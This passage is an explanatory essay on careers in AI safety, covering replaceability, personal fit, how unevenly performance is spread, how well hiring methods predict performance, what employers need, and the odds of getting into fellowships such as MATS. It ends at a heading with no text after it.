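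The numbers are rough. Answers to each question typically varied by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, so a few very high ones pull up the averages, and some respondents found the questions hard to understand. They were also valuing their own hiring decisions, and few managers would say the person they hired was no better than the runner-up. Someone who had applied for about 25 jobs asked in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* whether good candidates differ enough to justify months of tests and interviews.

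Having more applicants does not necessarily make the successful one more replaceable. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* models the difference in usefulness between a successful newcomer and the person they displace, which depends on how unequal talent is. If talent follows an exponential distribution, in which better candidates become rarer at a steady rate, the difference equals the usefulness of an average applicant, however many people apply. If talent is much more unequal than that, the difference grows with the number of applicants.

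The figures below are for a single post, with an average applicant counted as 1. The very unequal case uses a Fréchet distribution with a shape parameter of 2, one of a family that statisticians use for quantities with rare, enormous values.

| Applicants | Moderately unequal talent: best and second best | Very unequal talent: best and second best |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 and 4.2 | 10 and 5 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 and 6.5 | 32 and 16 |

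In the moderate case, the runner-up could do 80% to 90% of what the winner does, much as MacAskill supposed, and in the very unequal case, half. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for AI safety. The model also assumes that employers can tell who is best. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that even good assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. The real gap between an employer's first and second choices will therefore usually be smaller than it appears, and sometimes the runner-up would have been better.

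### The retraction

Todd's 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, withdrew two inferences people had been drawing from the replaceability argument. One was that a person in a harmful job can disregard the harm because somebody else would do it anyway. The other was that, for the same reason, a person in a valuable job makes hardly any difference.

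Todd's main objection was that the argument shows that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations might be responsible for saving 50 lives, which is still a lot. To conclude that the impact is negligible, someone would need to know that the employer could easily find a substitute at the same salary, and that the substitute would be about as good and would otherwise be doing little of value. People rarely know any of these things.

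80,000 Hours kept the underlying idea of counterfactual impact, and Todd still thought that most careers advice might be making a major mistake by ignoring it. The organisation also continued to use replaceability as an argument for donating, since hardly anyone else in a well-paid job would give away 30% of their salary, but Todd now considered this argument relatively weak.

The apology was for the way 80,000 Hours had explained all this. Todd had earlier denied, in a reply to Kuhn, that it ever told people the net direct impact of a harmful job was zero. In the retraction, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes come close to saying so, by presenting "a misleadingly simple view of replaceability" in which direct impact was typically near zero, and that it had been slow to correct people who repeated this view. Todd feared that some of them had been too ready to give up on jobs at high-impact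 organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

That fear seems justified, because the argument discourages the wrong people. A conscientious applicant imagines that someone better has applied and withdraws, while a more confident but less able one doesn't think about it. The worry has continued since the retraction. *Replaceability v contextualized worthiness* describes people who are afraid that taking a role could seriously harm the world by keeping out somebody better. The essay recommends that they ask whether they are well placed to do the job in the circumstances, rather than whether they are the best placed person anywhere.

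Replaceability is a poor reason not to apply. If a better candidate exists, the employer will probably choose that person, and the engineer will have lost some time by applying. Replaceability becomes useful to consider once she has an offer or two and has to choose.

### Two offers

Suppose a candidate gets two job offers. A small nonprofit that tests AI models wants someone to run its computer systems, contracts and recruitment. Four hundred people applied, and the director thinks the candidate is the only one who could do the job. A larger organisation wants a research engineer. Its four finalists were hard to rank, and she came out slightly ahead.

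Suppose the nonprofit would need nine months to find someone equally good if she turned it down, and that she would stay for three years if she accepted. By accepting, she gives the nonprofit nine months of work it would otherwise have gone without, a quarter of her total. She also frees the later recruit to spend the other 27 months elsewhere. If the larger organisation would get 97% as much from its second choice, she adds 3% there and frees the second choice to work elsewhere for all three years.

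Her contribution depends greatly on what the other person does with that freedom. The table gives it as a share of all the work she would do in each job.

| Job | The other person leaves the field | There is an even chance of either | The other person fills a safety post that would have stayed empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, no second candidate | 25% | 63% | 100% |
| Larger organisation, four close finalists | 3% | 52% | 100% |

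The offers look much more alike in the middle column than they did at first, but the columns are not equally likely for both jobs. An employer with four close finalists for one post has found more people with the right skills than it can use. Other employers may be in the same position, so one of the four may well end up back in ordinary software work. Someone who can do the nonprofit's job is rare, and another organisation will probably want to hire them. The nonprofit may also lose more from the vacancy than nine months of one person's work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that an organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers.

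So on replaceability alone, she should prefer the nonprofit. She might still choose the larger organisation because its work is three times as valuable, or because she would be miserable dealing with contracts. But she can decline the larger organisation's offer without much guilt, since one of the other three will start within a few weeks.

### Asking the employer

She can learn some of this by asking a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggests. The best time to ask is after an offer, when she no longer has to worry about sounding unsure of herself. Employers connected to effective altruism are used to the question.

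A manager who has just offered a candidate a job wants her to accept it, so a vague question will get a flattering answer. She will learn more by asking about specific events. Did the last search for a similar post end without a hire? When someone last turned down an offer, who got the job, and how long did it take? If she declined, would the organisation call another finalist straight away or advertise again?

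She can also ask whether the organisation has the money and the managers to hire two of the finalists. Accepting won't take a place from anyone else if it would hire every good candidate it can find. If it can hire only one person, she might ask the manager what the runner-up would do differently. The manager may reply that the runner-up has never worked on security and that the team would have to drop a project, which tells her what she would add. But if the manager can say only that she interviewed a little better, the choice between them was closer to chance.

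The employer probably can't tell her where the runner-up will go, and shouldn't tell her who it is, so she has to judge from what she knows about demand for the skills involved. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) lists Mandarin speakers and potential chiefs of staff among the people 38 leaders in the field found hardest to hire. A runner-up from either group would probably find other work soon.

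## How can a person find out whether they would be good at it?

The estimate of 23,000 lives assumed that the engineer would be about as productive as the average person in AI safety. If she achieved half as much, the estimate would fall to 11,500, and if she achieved three times as much, it would rise to 69,000. Career advisers call this factor personal fit.

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines it as a ratio. The top half is how productive a person would be in a job in the long term, and the bottom half is the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. The article then uses the ratio as a multiplier:

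total impact = average impact of the job × personal fit

The multiplication is straightforward if results rise in proportion to productivity. If people in a job prevent ten accidents a year on average, someone twice as productive would prevent twenty. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, a more recent guide, instead compares a person with the "typical" person in the field. Where a few people produce most of the results, the typical person achieves much less than the average, so someone who only matches the typical person has a fit below 1 relative to the average.

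Suppose the average safety researcher does three times as much to reduce the risk as the average person in AI security. The engineer guesses that her fit would be 0.5 for research and 2 for security. Research then scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and security scores 1 × 2 = 2, so she would do more good in the role that is less useful on average. But if her fit for research were 0.7, research would score 2.1, slightly more than security. She can't estimate her fit that precisely before trying the work, so she should treat scores this close as a tie.

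80,000 Hours advises people to draw up a shortlist of high-impact jobs and then choose between them mainly by fit. It also says that success in almost any field brings contacts, credibility and money, so fit multiplies career capital as well. Fit deserves more weight when people in the same job differ more in performance. If the best are only slightly better than the rest, a competent person should usually take the job with the higher average impact.

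### Do a few people produce most of the results?

Both articles cite the claim that in any field, the top 10% of contributors produce about half of the work, the bottom 50% produce about 15%, and the most prolific person produces about 100 times as much as the least prolific. The wording appears to come from a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied outstanding achievement in fields such as science, literature and music. *Age and the Entrepreneur* also draws on this review. The comparison must leave out everyone who tried but produced nothing, because nobody can be 100 times as prolific as someone with no output.

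Daniel and Todd's 2021 research review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, found no single pattern. Among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, the top 1% accounted for more than 80% of the value. Among physicists with long careers, the top 10% received 34% of the citations and wrote 24% of the papers.

Output is much more equal in ordinary jobs. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) puts the top tenth's share of output in such jobs at around a quarter, but this seems to be about twice the true figure. According to its own table, the best cook in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times as much as the median cook, so the top tenth of cooks can hardly do more than 22% of the cooking. The spread it reports implies that the top tenth's share is about 16% in jobs like cook and 13% in jobs like mail carrier.

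The table shows what these figures imply for people at different levels, as multiples of the field's average. The numbers for the bottom half in the first three rows depend on the curves Daniel and Todd used being about right.

| Field and measure | Average person in the top tenth | Average person in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs such as cook: output | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Physicists: papers written | 2.4 | 0.6 |
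| Physicists: citations | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Simonton's rule | 5 | 0.3 |

Personnel psychologists have argued about how performance is typically distributed. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged their field's assumption that it follows a bell curve. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and tested whether each sample fitted a bell curve or a power law, in which extreme results are much more common. The power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields, and the other samples gave similar results. They left out jobs where the only measure was a supervisor's rating, because a supervisor who grades on a curve will produce a bell curve however performance is actually distributed.

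Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the choice of measures had created much of the skew. They thought a fair measure should, among other things, combine many pieces of behaviour, cover a fixed period and include the full range of performers in comparable jobs. When they used measures closer to this standard, the bell curve fitted better.

Their objection is strong when applied to the data on researchers. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted only articles in the five leading journals of each field, and only people who had published at least one there, so a scientist with twenty good papers in other journals does not appear. But the reply has weaknesses too. Daniel and Todd point out that it tested the bell curve against an exponential distribution, which has fewer extreme values than the power law O'Boyle and Aguinis proposed.

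The two sides also define performance differently, one as what people do at work and the other as the results of that work. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should care about the results, which are usually more skewed.

One possible reason is that complex work depends on several abilities that multiply. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley listed eight things that a scientist needs to do to publish a paper, from thinking of a good problem to persisting with revisions. Someone who is 20% better than a colleague at all eight will publish 4.3 times as much if the abilities multiply, but only 20% more if they add up. If they multiply, someone hopeless at one of them will also publish nothing. Studies of ordinary jobs tend to find that abilities add up. Daniel and Todd suspect that research is closer to multiplying, but nobody has measured this for AI safety. If they are right, the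 engineer should focus most on her weakest skill, because excellent programming won't help much if she never finishes a project.

### Skill and luck

Large differences in people's results matter to the engineer only if someone can predict, at least roughly, who will get the good results. A lottery also produces a few enormous winners, but nobody can predict who they will be.

The best evidence that anyone can do this comes from physics. In a 2016 study that Daniel and Todd describe, Sinatra and colleagues examined 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least twenty years. In their model, a paper's citations equal the physicist's ability, which stays the same throughout a career, multiplied by luck, which varies from paper to paper. Moving from the median to the 90th percentile multiplies a paper's citations by 1.8 for ability and by 3.4 for luck.

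On these figures, if a physicist at the 90th percentile of ability and a median physicist each publish one paper, the more able one gets more citations only about two times in three. With ten papers each, that rises to about six times in seven. Luck largely averages out over a career, and Sinatra and colleagues could predict a physicist's later standing reasonably well from the first 20 papers. The engineer will have only one or two small projects to judge by, so neither a success nor a failure should change her mind much.

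Luck also limits how much any prediction can promise. If results are the product of some measurable ability *X* and independent luck *L*, the best prediction for a given person is

*X* × (the average of *L*)

Predictions of how well people will do vary only as much as their ability does, even if their results vary far more. The top tenth of physicists on a perfect measure of ability would get about 2.1 times the average number of citations per paper, but real measures are much less accurate.

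There is reason to be sceptical of claims that a small improvement in fit transforms a person's prospects. 80,000 Hours suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field like research could make expected output several times higher. In the physics data, however, someone at the 90th percentile has only about 50% more career citations than someone at the 80th (3.1 times the median, compared with 2.1 times). That is still a good reason to prefer one job to another, but other differences between the jobs matter too.

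Daniel and Todd ended their review slightly less confident that anyone can foresee very large differences. They still guess that such differences are common in complex work, but say this guess relies more on general impressions of the world than on the studies.

### What to expect before knowing anything

If a field of ten people followed Simonton's rule and produced 100 useful results a year, one person would produce 50, the next four would produce 8.75 each, and the other five would produce 3 each. The mean would be 10 and the median 5.9.

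A newcomer who has no idea where she would rank is equally likely to end up in any of the ten positions, so her expected output is the mean, 10. She will probably produce less than that, as nine of the ten people do, but her one chance in ten of producing 50 makes up for it. The mean is therefore the right figure for estimating how much good she would do. If she wants to know whether she will be proud of her record or keep getting grants, the median is a better guide.

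Half of her expected output comes from the one-in-ten chance that she will be the star, so evidence about that chance matters a great deal. Her expected output would fall from 10 to 5.6 if she learned that she would certainly not be the star, and would rise to 14.4 if new evidence doubled her chance to one in five.

She also has to use the average of the right group. The physicists in the study had all lasted at least twenty years, so their average leaves out people who gave up after two. Until someone hires her, she should start from the average for everyone who tries to enter the field, which is probably lower than the average for those already in it. Once an employer has chosen her from several hundred applicants, she can reasonably start from the average of its staff.

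Her record in similar work should then move the estimate up or down. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a graduate student in the top quarter of a class, half of which goes on to academia. If the better half goes on, the student would be in the top half of academics. This is slightly optimistic, because part of a good record is usually luck that won't be repeated. For the same reason, someone with a poor record can expect to do a little better than it suggests. The engineer should compare herself with people who have had about as much practice as she has. 80,000 Hours thinks that how fast she improves is probably a better guide to her long-term prospects than how good she is now.

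### How well can anyone predict performance?

Psychologists have studied how employers choose people for about a century. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines the results and reports how strongly each method correlates with later performance, where 0 means the method is useless and 1 means it is perfect. The last column of the table converts the correlation into a chance, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

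| What the employer looks at | Correlation with performance | Chance that the better-scoring of two candidates does the job better |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Match between interests and job | 0.24 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of relevant experience | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate about traits the job requires, then scores the answers. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer talks with the candidate and forms an impression. A work sample is a short task that resembles the job.

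Older estimates were higher, at 0.54 for work samples and 0.38 for unstructured interviews. People who get hired are more alike than people who apply, so a test looks less useful among employees than it would among applicants. Researchers had raised their figures to allow for this. Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers often raised them too much, by applying a correction meant for studies of applicants to studies of existing staff. Newer data also lowered some of the figures.

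A correlation of 0.4 is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because small advantages add up. It is much less useful for predicting how one person will perform. Someone who scores at the 90th percentile on such a test can expect to perform at about the 70th, and has roughly a 20% chance of performing in the top tenth, compared with 10% for someone chosen at random. Someone who scores at the 10th percentile has only a 2.5% chance of performing in the top tenth, but still has a 29% chance of doing better than the median. So one bad result is a poor reason to give up, unless the engineer was counting on being exceptional.

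Results also vary a lot around these averages. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues estimate that about one setting in ten would have a correlation below 0.18. Most of the studies cover ordinary jobs, and performance often means a supervisor's rating. According to 80,000 Hours, the data cover only a couple of years ahead, and longer predictions are probably worse. On the other hand, the people in the studies had already decided that the job might suit them. A test would probably separate good and bad prospects better in the whole population, which includes many people who would be hopeless at the job.

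The biggest problem for the engineer is that somebody else judges the candidates in these studies. 80,000 Hours infers from the table that she should ask people in the field which traits matter most and then consider how she compares. That is sensible advice, but it leaves her to judge herself, and a structured interview works partly because the interviewer has seen other candidates and has no stake in flattering this one.

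Her intuition is unlikely to help much either. A chess grandmaster has good intuitions about moves after playing thousands of games and quickly seeing the results. People make only a few big career decisions and wait years to find out how they went, by which time the job market has changed. The figure for experience is also a reason not to assume that six years of programming at a bank prove much by themselves. What she built in those years would be better evidence.

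### A ladder of cheap tests

80,000 Hours recommends starting with the quickest ways to find out more and reconsidering after each one. The times below come from its guide. The results listed as reasons to continue or stop are suggestions for an engineer considering technical safety research.

| Step | Time | Continue if | Stop or try another role if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read career guides and a few recent papers, and ask an AI model about the daily work | 2–5 hours | She can describe an ordinary Tuesday in the job and would like to have one | She likes the idea of being a researcher but not the hours of debugging |
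| Talk to someone who does the job, and to a friend who knows her well | 4 hours | Neither of them sees an obstacle that she couldn't remove | There is a requirement she can't meet, such as moving abroad |
| Talk to three more people in the field and read a book or two | 20 hours | Most of them think she could get hired in the time she can afford | Several of them independently point out the same serious weakness |
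| Do a small research project | 1–4 weeks | She gets a result and is working much faster by the end | She is still stuck after getting help, and dreads going back to it |
| Take a fellowship, placement or temporary contract | 2–24 months | A mentor who has seen many newcomers would hire her | The mentor wouldn't, and a second person who knows her work agrees |

The first three steps take less than 30 hours, so she can do them over a few weekends without telling the bank. 80,000 Hours often meets people who skip these steps and apply for a master's degree to find out whether they would like a subject, when they could have read a textbook first.

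The conversations will be more useful if she asks for predictions. Most people will encourage a stranger who seems keen and polite, but a hiring manager may tell her, if she asks, how many of the last ten people with her background got through the first round. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five predictions from people who know the field. Averaging reduces mistakes that differ between advisers, but not mistakes they all make, such as being too impressed by the name of her university.

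Employers have given some benchmarks for the project. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a would-be research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk straight away to anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Four weeks of full-time work is only about 160 hours, so she should choose a short paper or reproduce just one experiment from a longer one.

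80,000 Hours published these benchmarks a few years ago. AI tools can now write much of the code in such a project, so finishing one is weaker evidence of ability than it used to be. She will learn more from how she handled the parts the tools left to her, including whether she noticed when a result was too good to be true and whether she could decide what to try next without asking anyone.

Other roles need different projects. Someone interested in governance could write a four-page memo on a law that a parliament is debating, and ask a person who works on that law whether they would pass the memo to a colleague. Someone interested in theoretical research could spend two weeks on an open problem. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was open to hiring theorists without any research background. It said it looked for original ideas, practice in proving theorems or designing algorithms,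 broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and evidence of having thought hard about how to align AI.

There is little evidence that a fellowship predicts performance best, even though it resembles the job more closely than any of the earlier steps. An older review reported a correlation of 0.44 between trial periods and job performance, but Sackett and colleagues set the figure aside because it came from a single 1972 report on the petroleum industry that gave almost no details. A fellow's results also depend on the mentor and the team. 80,000 Hours mentions a study of star investment analysts who tended to fall in the rankings after moving to another firm. The engineer might do badly with a mentor who cancels every meeting, but do well elsewhere.

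She should be lenient with herself on the early steps and stricter on the later ones. If she wrongly carries on after a discouraging conversation, she loses a few weeks, but if she wrongly stops, she may miss a career that would have suited her and never find out. The last step is different because a second or third fellowship costs months of income and takes a place that another newcomer could have had. Writing down beforehand what result would make her stop also helps, since almost anyone can find an excuse for a bad result afterwards.

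A person doesn't have to complete every test of fit before deciding. 80,000 Hours suggests that people stop investigating when their best guess stops changing, or when they have used up the time they set aside for the decision. They may still feel very unsure at that point. A job they could leave after six months needs much less investigation than a five-year doctorate.

### Two ways to misjudge oneself

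Some capable people are convinced that they are not good enough and that others will soon discover it, which psychologists call impostor feelings. Others are sure of abilities they don't have. General encouragement, such as "Just apply, you're better than you think", therefore helps the first group but misleads the second.

Experience also corrects overconfidence more easily than impostor feelings. An overconfident person who applies and fails can learn from it, but someone with impostor feelings may never apply, so no employer can tell her that she was wrong about herself.

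It is easy to mistake an accurate judgement of one's ability for an impostor feeling. If output in a field is as unequal as citations among physicists, about two thirds of the people in it are below average, and someone who suspects that she would be one of them may well be right. But she would be wrong to conclude that she has nothing to contribute. If the average job in AI safety is as valuable as the favourable estimates suggest, someone with a fit of 0.6 could still do more good there than in most other places. She may also be comparing herself with the researchers she has heard of, who lead teams and give interviews and come mostly from the top tenth.

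There is some evidence that people can trust their own feelings over bad news, even when they have paid for a good forecast. A Canadian programme assesses inventions for a fee and predicts whether they will sell. Daniel and Todd report that 55% of the inventions with its highest rating succeeded commercially, and none of those with its lowest rating did. Many inventors still spent money on ideas the programme had judged hopeless.

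Early success can mislead people too. Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* describes research in which the most promising children in a discipline rarely reached the very top as adults. An engineer who has always been the best programmer among their peers may not stand out in AI safety.

She can find out whether she tends to overestimate or underestimate herself by making predictions before each step of the ladder. She might write down a 30% chance that she will reproduce the experiment within four weeks, and a 20% chance that at least three of the five people she consults will encourage her to apply. One surprise means little, but if she does better than she predicted in eight cases out of ten, she should raise her estimate of her fit, even if she still feels like a fraud.

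## Whom do AI safety employers need, and whom do they turn away?

Whether anyone will hire the engineer depends on what employers lack as well as on her own abilities. Three organisations have recently asked employers about this. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. 80,000 Hours carried out its survey of 38 leaders the same year, and BlueDot Impact talked to more than ten hiring managers.

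None of these sources had a representative sample. Teichman's report synthesises impressions, mostly from technical organisations. 80,000 Hours lists the common answers without saying how many people gave each, and BlueDot ends its summary by recommending its own course. But MATS and BlueDot both reported that employers have little room for beginners, an unwelcome finding for organisations that train them.

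### What the jobs demand

Research taste, as Teichman's report calls it, may be the most important ability in technical research and the hardest to teach. A researcher with taste can tell, without constant guidance, which questions are worth pursuing, how much to attempt in one project and what to drop. Suppose a team leader asks two newcomers, both of whom can program, to study whether a model hides its mistakes. Without close supervision, one spends four months building an enormous set of test questions. The other spends three days on a crude version, notices that the answers depend mostly on how she words the question, and changes the plan on her own.

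Most technical employers currently want what MATS calls "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of research. A typical organisation has one "connector", who founded it to pursue a new idea, and everyone else iterates. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

At the big AI companies, putting safety research into a product is a separate job from doing the research. An engineer might have to make a model refuse dangerous requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can study this properly outside the companies, and the companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. Our engineer may have learned the programming skills in six years at a bank, but she would be at a disadvantage as an outside applicant.

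She may have a better chance in security. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised 3,654 AI safety and security posts on its job board. In an analysis of these posts, 49% of the 645 at large AI companies required information security skills, compared with 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that very few programmes train people for security work.

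Governance employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist, what a regulator can do and how Congress differs from the executive branch. Such a candidate might write an excellent memo on testing AI models but send it to a politician who isn't on the relevant committee, a month after the committee agreed the bill's text. Policy staff also need the temperament to build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept a law that contains a third of what they wanted, and start again when a bill fails.

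People learn little of this from reading, so employers value placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks more than policy papers written in isolation. Leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years of general policy work was plenty, which can include legal work or contributing to public consultations. There is less evidence here than for research, because MATS interviewed fewer people in governance and hardly anyone else has published recent information.

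Citizenship and location requirements rule some able people out of policy work, which gives others an advantage. 80,000 Hours lists European citizens who know about AI, and people with policy experience, among those employers struggle to find. A Portuguese lawyer who spends six months learning about AI may therefore face less competition than a better-qualified machine learning graduate.

Supporting roles differ in how much knowledge of AI safety they require. An accountant or a contracts lawyer can usually come from outside the field, but someone who runs a research programme or recruits its staff normally needs to know the field already. For senior operations posts, employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in the mission.

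Research managers keep other people's projects on course, and they don't need to be great researchers. Someone who quickly sees why a colleague is stuck, but rarely has an original idea, may do more good as a manager than as a researcher. People who train others need a wide network and a good sense of which skills the field will need next, or they will prepare their students for jobs that don't exist.

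Grantmakers have to understand many kinds of proposals and spot the errors in them quickly. Only 30 to 60 people do this for AI safety worldwide, which limits how much good donors' money can do. Advisers disagree about how much experience the job takes. 80,000 Hours says people often move into it after mastering a field, but Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes that even junior staff can help develop its technical funding strategy. Another grantmaker, who started young, said that funders often hire young people because experienced ones are too valuable elsewhere.

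### Advertised jobs and scarce people

Research was the most common requirement on the 80,000 Hours job board. It applied to 43% of the posts, compared with 24% for policy, 21% for software engineering, 19% each for operations and information security, and 14% for management. Many posts required more than one of these.

Counting advertisements doesn't show whether the field is shortest of researchers, because a post that attracts five excellent candidates in a week counts the same as one that stays open for nine months. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, research advertisements attract dozens of qualified applicants, while advertisements for other roles often attract only a few. The board also omits jobs that employers fill privately, which probably include many of the senior ones.

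Training programmes partly cause the imbalance. Most fellowships select for research skill, so a gifted organiser may not get into the programmes that would introduce her to employers. Even the students who run university AI safety groups, who already have some practice at building the field, mostly hope to become researchers. Yet of 349 leadership posts on the job board, 52% required management skills and only 9% required research skills.

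### Why employers with money turn people away

Organisations that complain of a talent shortage also reject almost everyone who applies. According to MATS, this is because experienced researchers can each supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. An employer whose researchers cannot supervise anyone else has to hire people who can work independently.

Suppose a nonprofit has four senior researchers and enough money to hire six more people. Each senior researcher can properly supervise two juniors, and together they already supervise seven, so they can take on one more. Four hundred people apply. Sixty would be excellent after a year of close guidance, and three could work independently from the start, but one of those three takes a job elsewhere. The nonprofit hires the other two and one of the sixty, leaves three posts empty and rejects 396 people. The director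 couldn't find all the staff she needed, even though 59 of the people she rejected would have been good at the job after a year of guidance that her team couldn't provide.

A bigger grant would pay for a seventh post but wouldn't produce a fifth supervisor. The shortage should ease as juniors become able to supervise others, but a small nonprofit has limited reason to spend two years training someone whom a richer AI company may then hire. (Some larger organisations had a different problem. They could have supervised more people, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them.)

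MATS has run into the same constraint. For its winter 2024–25 programme, it recruited fewer mentors than it had hoped and took only 77 fellows. In a comment on a later article, Ryan Kidd of MATS described mentors as its main clients. They volunteer their time and want to work only with the best applicants, and strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows.

Because supervision is scarce and a bad hire could take up half of a senior researcher's week, employers also want to hear from someone who has worked with the candidate and whose standards they know. Academic references rarely help because, as one of Teichman's interviewees put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A researcher the employer knows can offer a comparison, for example by saying that the candidate was the best of eight fellows. Interviewees thought such an endorsement was worth more than a degree,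 an interview or even publications.

Much of a fellowship's value is that a mentor can watch someone for months before any employer commits to them. Employers disagree about how long this period should last. Some told MATS that three months is too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others would prefer four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

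In MATS's summer 2026 round, 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation made a mentor's shortlist, compared with 7.2% of those without one, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026). The connection probably helps, but it can't explain the whole difference, because many applicants with such a referee had presumably already worked in the field.

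It is less clear that these references predict good work. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) compares 86 fellows from an earlier round. Mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 to fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.31 to the others. Adding this information about referees to the reviewers' scores did not improve predictions of the ratings. The sample is small and records only where the referee worked, so a detailed endorsement may well predict more.

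### Experienced outsiders

People who change careers late often have the independence employers want but lack the contacts. In interviews, thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy and law described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had attempted. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others couldn't tell what employers were looking for, or were asked by interviewers which events and programmes they had attended.

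Most of the career changers in this research came forward after an earlier article on the same difficulties, so the research probably leaves out people who got in easily. The employers also had reasons to be careful. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

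Some employers probably reject people they should hire. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one interviewee said a CV might get 30 seconds of attention. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that almost nobody is good enough. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. That may be sensible if a bad hire would disrupt the whole team, but an organisation that expects dangerous AI within a few years should also count a year with an empty post as a serious loss.

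### The odds of getting into a fellowship

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, citing research its author had not yet published. Pivotal, a research fellowship, says it usually accepts about 3% and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 but one in eighteen in 2026. The table shows how many of the 2026 applicants reached each stage, using counts from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

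| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36% |
| At least one mentor took an active interest, for example by setting a test | 519 | 24% |
| Made at least one mentor's shortlist | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

Getting this far takes time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes a MATS application that took 22 hours, including 13 on questions for particular mentors, and didn't lead to an offer. If all 804 people who reached the mentors' review in 2026 spent that long, their applications took nearly nine years of full-time work in total.

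An acceptance rate is an average over everyone who applies, including people who have barely heard of AI safety. The engineer's chance could be several times higher or lower. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so the rate doesn't mean that each programme is full. These fellowships may be holding to a fixed standard or failing to notice good applicants.

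Despite the low rates, many people complete these programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and gives a rough guess of a few hundred more from governance fellowships.

### Do four in five fellows stay?

MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field. Chris Clay, who compiled more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, also found a rate of roughly 80%. These figures are encouraging, but they may mislead applicants in several ways.

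Clay made the estimate quickly, without formally defining what counts as working in AI safety. MATS is also one of the most prestigious programmes, so its alumni probably find jobs more easily than people from short or remote programmes. MATS warns that mainly engaged and successful alumni answered its 2025 survey, and it treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact (MATS, 2026).

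The figure is also hard to apply to this year's fellows. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows stayed, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to a field of a few thousand. The field would have to grow by about half in a year, while employers say they can't supervise the juniors they already have. Some fellows are counted twice, since about one in eight people in Clay's data had done another fellowship first, but far too few to make that growth realistic. So people who finish in 2026 will probably find it harder to stay than those who finished in 2023.

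The figure also doesn't show what the fellowships achieved. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 training programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. In MATS's survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field without the programme.

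Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. The programmes already have the application scores, and anyone can look up where most of these people work now. Kidd objected to a commenter's more drastic suggestion of admitting some applicants by lottery, saying a weaker group of fellows would waste scarce mentors' time. That is a fair objection to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters's comparison would use past applicants and needn't change who gets in.

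### What a rejection tells her

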